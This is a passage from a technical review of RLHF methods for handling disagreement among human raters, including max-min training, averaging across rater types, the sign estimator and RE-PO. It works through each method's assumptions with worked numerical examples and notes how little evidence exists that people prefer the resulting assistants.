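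No participant saw the trained assistants. Two experts checked GPT-4o-mini's scores on 50 answers and agreed with them 85% of the time, but the comparison between the groups' assistants still depended on how that one model scored emotional awareness. Conservative and Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants had, so they might also have thought more highly of the assistants trained on their own ratings.

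### Serving the worst-off group

An earlier method gives dissenting groups much more power. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, learn a separate reward $r_u$ for each group of raters u and then train one assistant π to maximise the reward of whichever group is worst off:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u}\ E_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(y)\big]$$

The method also applies the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. To find the groups, it starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their choices. It then retrains each model on the raters assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The developer therefore needs to know which choices came from the same person.

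In a small test, 80% of simulated raters wanted film-review text to be positive and 20% wanted it to be short. GPT-2 trained on a single reward wrote positive but long text, while the max-min version wrote text that was both positive and short. The majority gave up little here because the same text could satisfy both groups.

In a larger test, GPT-4 played the raters and later judged the assistants' answers to 50 prompts. The table shows how often each assistant beat its starting model, averaged over three pairs of groups:

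| Training | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Single reward, ten A raters for each B rater | 55.0% | 45.4% |

A single reward clearly served group B badly when B was a small minority. But the researchers tested the grouping step on groups of equal size, so the middle row is the fairest comparison with max-min. The gaps in that row could be due to chance because there were so few prompts.

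Max-min can also be very costly for the majority. Suppose 90% of users are in one group and 10% in another, and they value two answers as follows:

| | Majority (90%) | Minority (10%) | Average | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 8 | 2 | 7.4 | 2 |
| Answer B | 4 | 3 | 3.9 | 3 |

Maximising the average selects A, while max-min selects B, under which nine people in ten lose 4 points and the tenth gains 1. Max-min ignores group sizes, so it would still choose B if the minority were one user in a million. A tiny group that dislikes nearly everything could therefore determine how the assistant behaves.

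*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) repeated the film-review test with smaller minorities and found that max-min training served them worse as their share fell. A likely reason is that a small group supplies too little data to learn its reward well. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead ties a group's influence to its estimated size, and also uses size to limit how much a group can gain by misreporting.

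### What the average requires

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, point out a more basic problem with max-min. Comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, so a developer could add 5 to both of the minority's values without changing any predicted choice. The minority would then value A at 7 and B at 8. The lowest values would be 7 for A and 4 for B, so max-min would select A instead of B. The average favors A by 3.5 points both before and after the change.

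They prove that, under mild conditions, a rule that combines the groups' rewards for each answer can avoid this problem only if it is a weighted sum. They prefer to weight everyone equally, but accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) still focuses on the worst-off group but minimises its regret, which is how far it falls short of its own best option. Adding a constant to all of a group's rewards doesn't change its regret. In the example, A leaves the minority 1 point short and B leaves the majority 4 points short, so this rule selects A.

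Anonymous comparisons cannot reveal average utility, so Shirali and colleagues worked out what extra information about raters would help. The least demanding option is to link two comparisons made by the same person. If $\Delta_u$ is the reward gap between answers A and B for user type u, and $\bar\Delta$ is the average gap, then A's share of the votes is approximately

$$\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\operatorname{Var}(\Delta_u)$$

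where σ'' is the second derivative of the logistic function. Standard training uses only the first term. Suppose half of users prefer A by 2 and the other half are indifferent, so the average gap is 1. If everyone had a gap of 1, A would win 73.1% of votes, but in this population it wins 69.0%. Standard training interprets that as a gap of only 0.80. With the second term, the formula predicts 68.6%, which is much closer to the real vote.

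A developer can estimate the variance from linked comparisons by training a model to predict how likely one person is to make both choices. The two comparisons can involve different prompts, so nobody has to rate the same pair twice. But the formula uses the model's prediction for a repeated pair, so the model has to generalise to a case it may never have seen.

The most demanding option is to have every type of user label every pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each type's odds of choosing A are $e^{\Delta_u}$. The odds multiply when the types vote independently, so

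$$\ln\frac{P(\text{all choose A})}{P(\text{all choose B})}=\sum_u \Delta_u$$

Dividing by the number of types gives the average gap, so a developer can train the assistant correctly using only the pairs on which all types agree. Shirali and colleagues also prove that, with more than three types, any DPO-style loss that reliably produces the best assistant for the average user must ignore every pair on which types disagree.

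This does not mean the dissent is noise, because a type of rater that strongly opposes A makes unanimous votes for A rare, so its view still affects the result. In Ali and colleagues' unanimous version, however, about three people rated each answer, and nothing ensured that they included every type.

Ignoring contested pairs discards a lot of data. Two types of rater with reward gaps of 3 and −1 between the same two responses would agree only 29% of the time, and adding more types would usually lower that further. As a more practical alternative, Shirali and colleagues suggest training a reward model for each type, averaging the scores and using the averages to relabel the data.

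A test of the unanimous method on Llama 3 8B used three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. DPO that ignored the types agreed with the true average on 67.4% of test pairs, and the unanimous method agreed on 71.7%. For reward models, the figures were 89.6% and 93.9%. The simulated raters voted repeatedly until they agreed, so the method lost no data, which would not be possible with real people. The test also used existing pairs of answers and did not assess what the trained assistant wrote.

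### Changing how pooled comparisons are fitted

In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) propose a method that needs no information about raters. They show, for a simplified model, that standard training recovers a weighted average of people's tastes, in which the people with the firmest preferences count least. A person's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over comparisons, where p is their chance of choosing response A. Someone who always chooses at random has a weight of 0.25, while someone who picks their favorite 99% of the time has a weight of about 0.01.

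The sign estimator replaces the usual loss with one that depends only on whether the reward model ranks the pair as the rater did:

$$L=-E\big[s\cdot\operatorname{sign}(r_A-r_B)\big]$$

Here s is 1 if the rater chose A and −1 if the rater chose B. This loss changes in jumps, so training instead uses a smooth curve that gradually becomes steeper.

In effect, the sign estimator fits the majority's choice on each pair. That choice also has the higher average utility if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, as many economic models of consumer choice assume. Without symmetry, the method can fail. Aouad and colleagues illustrate the flaw in standard training with a population in which 70% prefer A by 1 and 30% prefer B by at least 3. If the 30% prefer B by exactly 3, B's average utility is higher by 0.2, but A gets 52.6% of votes, so the sign estimator would also choose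 A. Nor would the method help the low-income students who need to hear about the Pell Grant, because they are outvoted.

The researchers tested the method on 200 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini from real people's survey answers. Standard training disagreed with the group's average preference on about 12% of pairs, compared with 8% for the sign estimator, even though the data were not symmetric. They also tried the grouping method from *MaxMin-RLHF*. It improved on standard training with two groups, but results worsened with three or five, and the sign estimator did better than all three versions. They did not train an assistant on any of these rewards.

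### What each method assumes about dissent

*RE-PO* (2025) describes a method that treats dissent mainly as error. It estimates each rater's reliability during training and gives less weight to those who seem unreliable. In training on MultiPref, this raised Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses an AI judge, from 36.7% to 41.1%. Unlike filters that use repeated ratings to find people who contradict themselves, this method can also penalise someone who consistently holds an unusual view.

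| Method | Assumption about dissent | Information needed about raters |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | Each rating is informative | None |
| *RE-PO* | Frequent dissenters are probably unreliable | Who gave each rating |
| Max-min | Each group's preference is valid, whatever the group's size | Who gave each rating |
| Average across types | Everyone's preference is valid and its strength matters | Linked comparisons, or labels from every type |
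| Sign estimator | Preferences are valid and balance out around the average | None |

None of these methods checks whether its assumption is true. If a group of raters misread the guidelines in the same way, max-min could give them their own reward model and let them control the training. *RE-PO* would probably give them less weight, but it could also give less weight to a minority with different values. All five methods also produce one assistant for everyone. Chua and colleagues warn that training designed to respect diversity can still reduce several acceptable answers to one.

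### Whether people prefer the resulting assistants

There is very little evidence that people prefer assistants trained to account for rater disagreement. Ali and colleagues, Chakraborty and colleagues, and *RE-PO* all used AI judges to score their assistants. Other work stops before evaluating an assistant's answers. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) changes only the reward model. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) finds that separate reward models fit groups of raters better, but leaves the generated answers for future work.

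AI judges are a poor substitute for people in rating personalised answers. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that trained reward models and strong AI judges, including GPT-5.4, reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with people's ratings. Part of this shortfall is unavoidable because the human raters agreed only moderately with one another.

In a blind test in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026), three volunteers compared an assistant that had learned a preference from feedback with one that received a persona in its prompt. Counting ties as half a win, the assistant that learned from feedback won 56.3% of 96 comparisons of single replies and 56.0% of 100 comparisons of tutoring dialogues. Either margin could be due to chance. The volunteers also judged how well the answers fitted a preference they were given rather than their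 own.

Companies can test assistants on far more people. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of eight new versions of Meta's social chatbots increased engagement in week-long live tests. But each version differed from the last in many ways, so the tests do not show what any one treatment of disagreement contributed. People may also keep chatting with an assistant for reasons other than the quality of its answers.

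None of the studies of a single shared assistant tested whether the dissenting raters preferred the result. The closest evidence comes from the blind test with returning PRISM participants, who had supplied the ratings and then judged the assistants, but that experiment tested personalisation.
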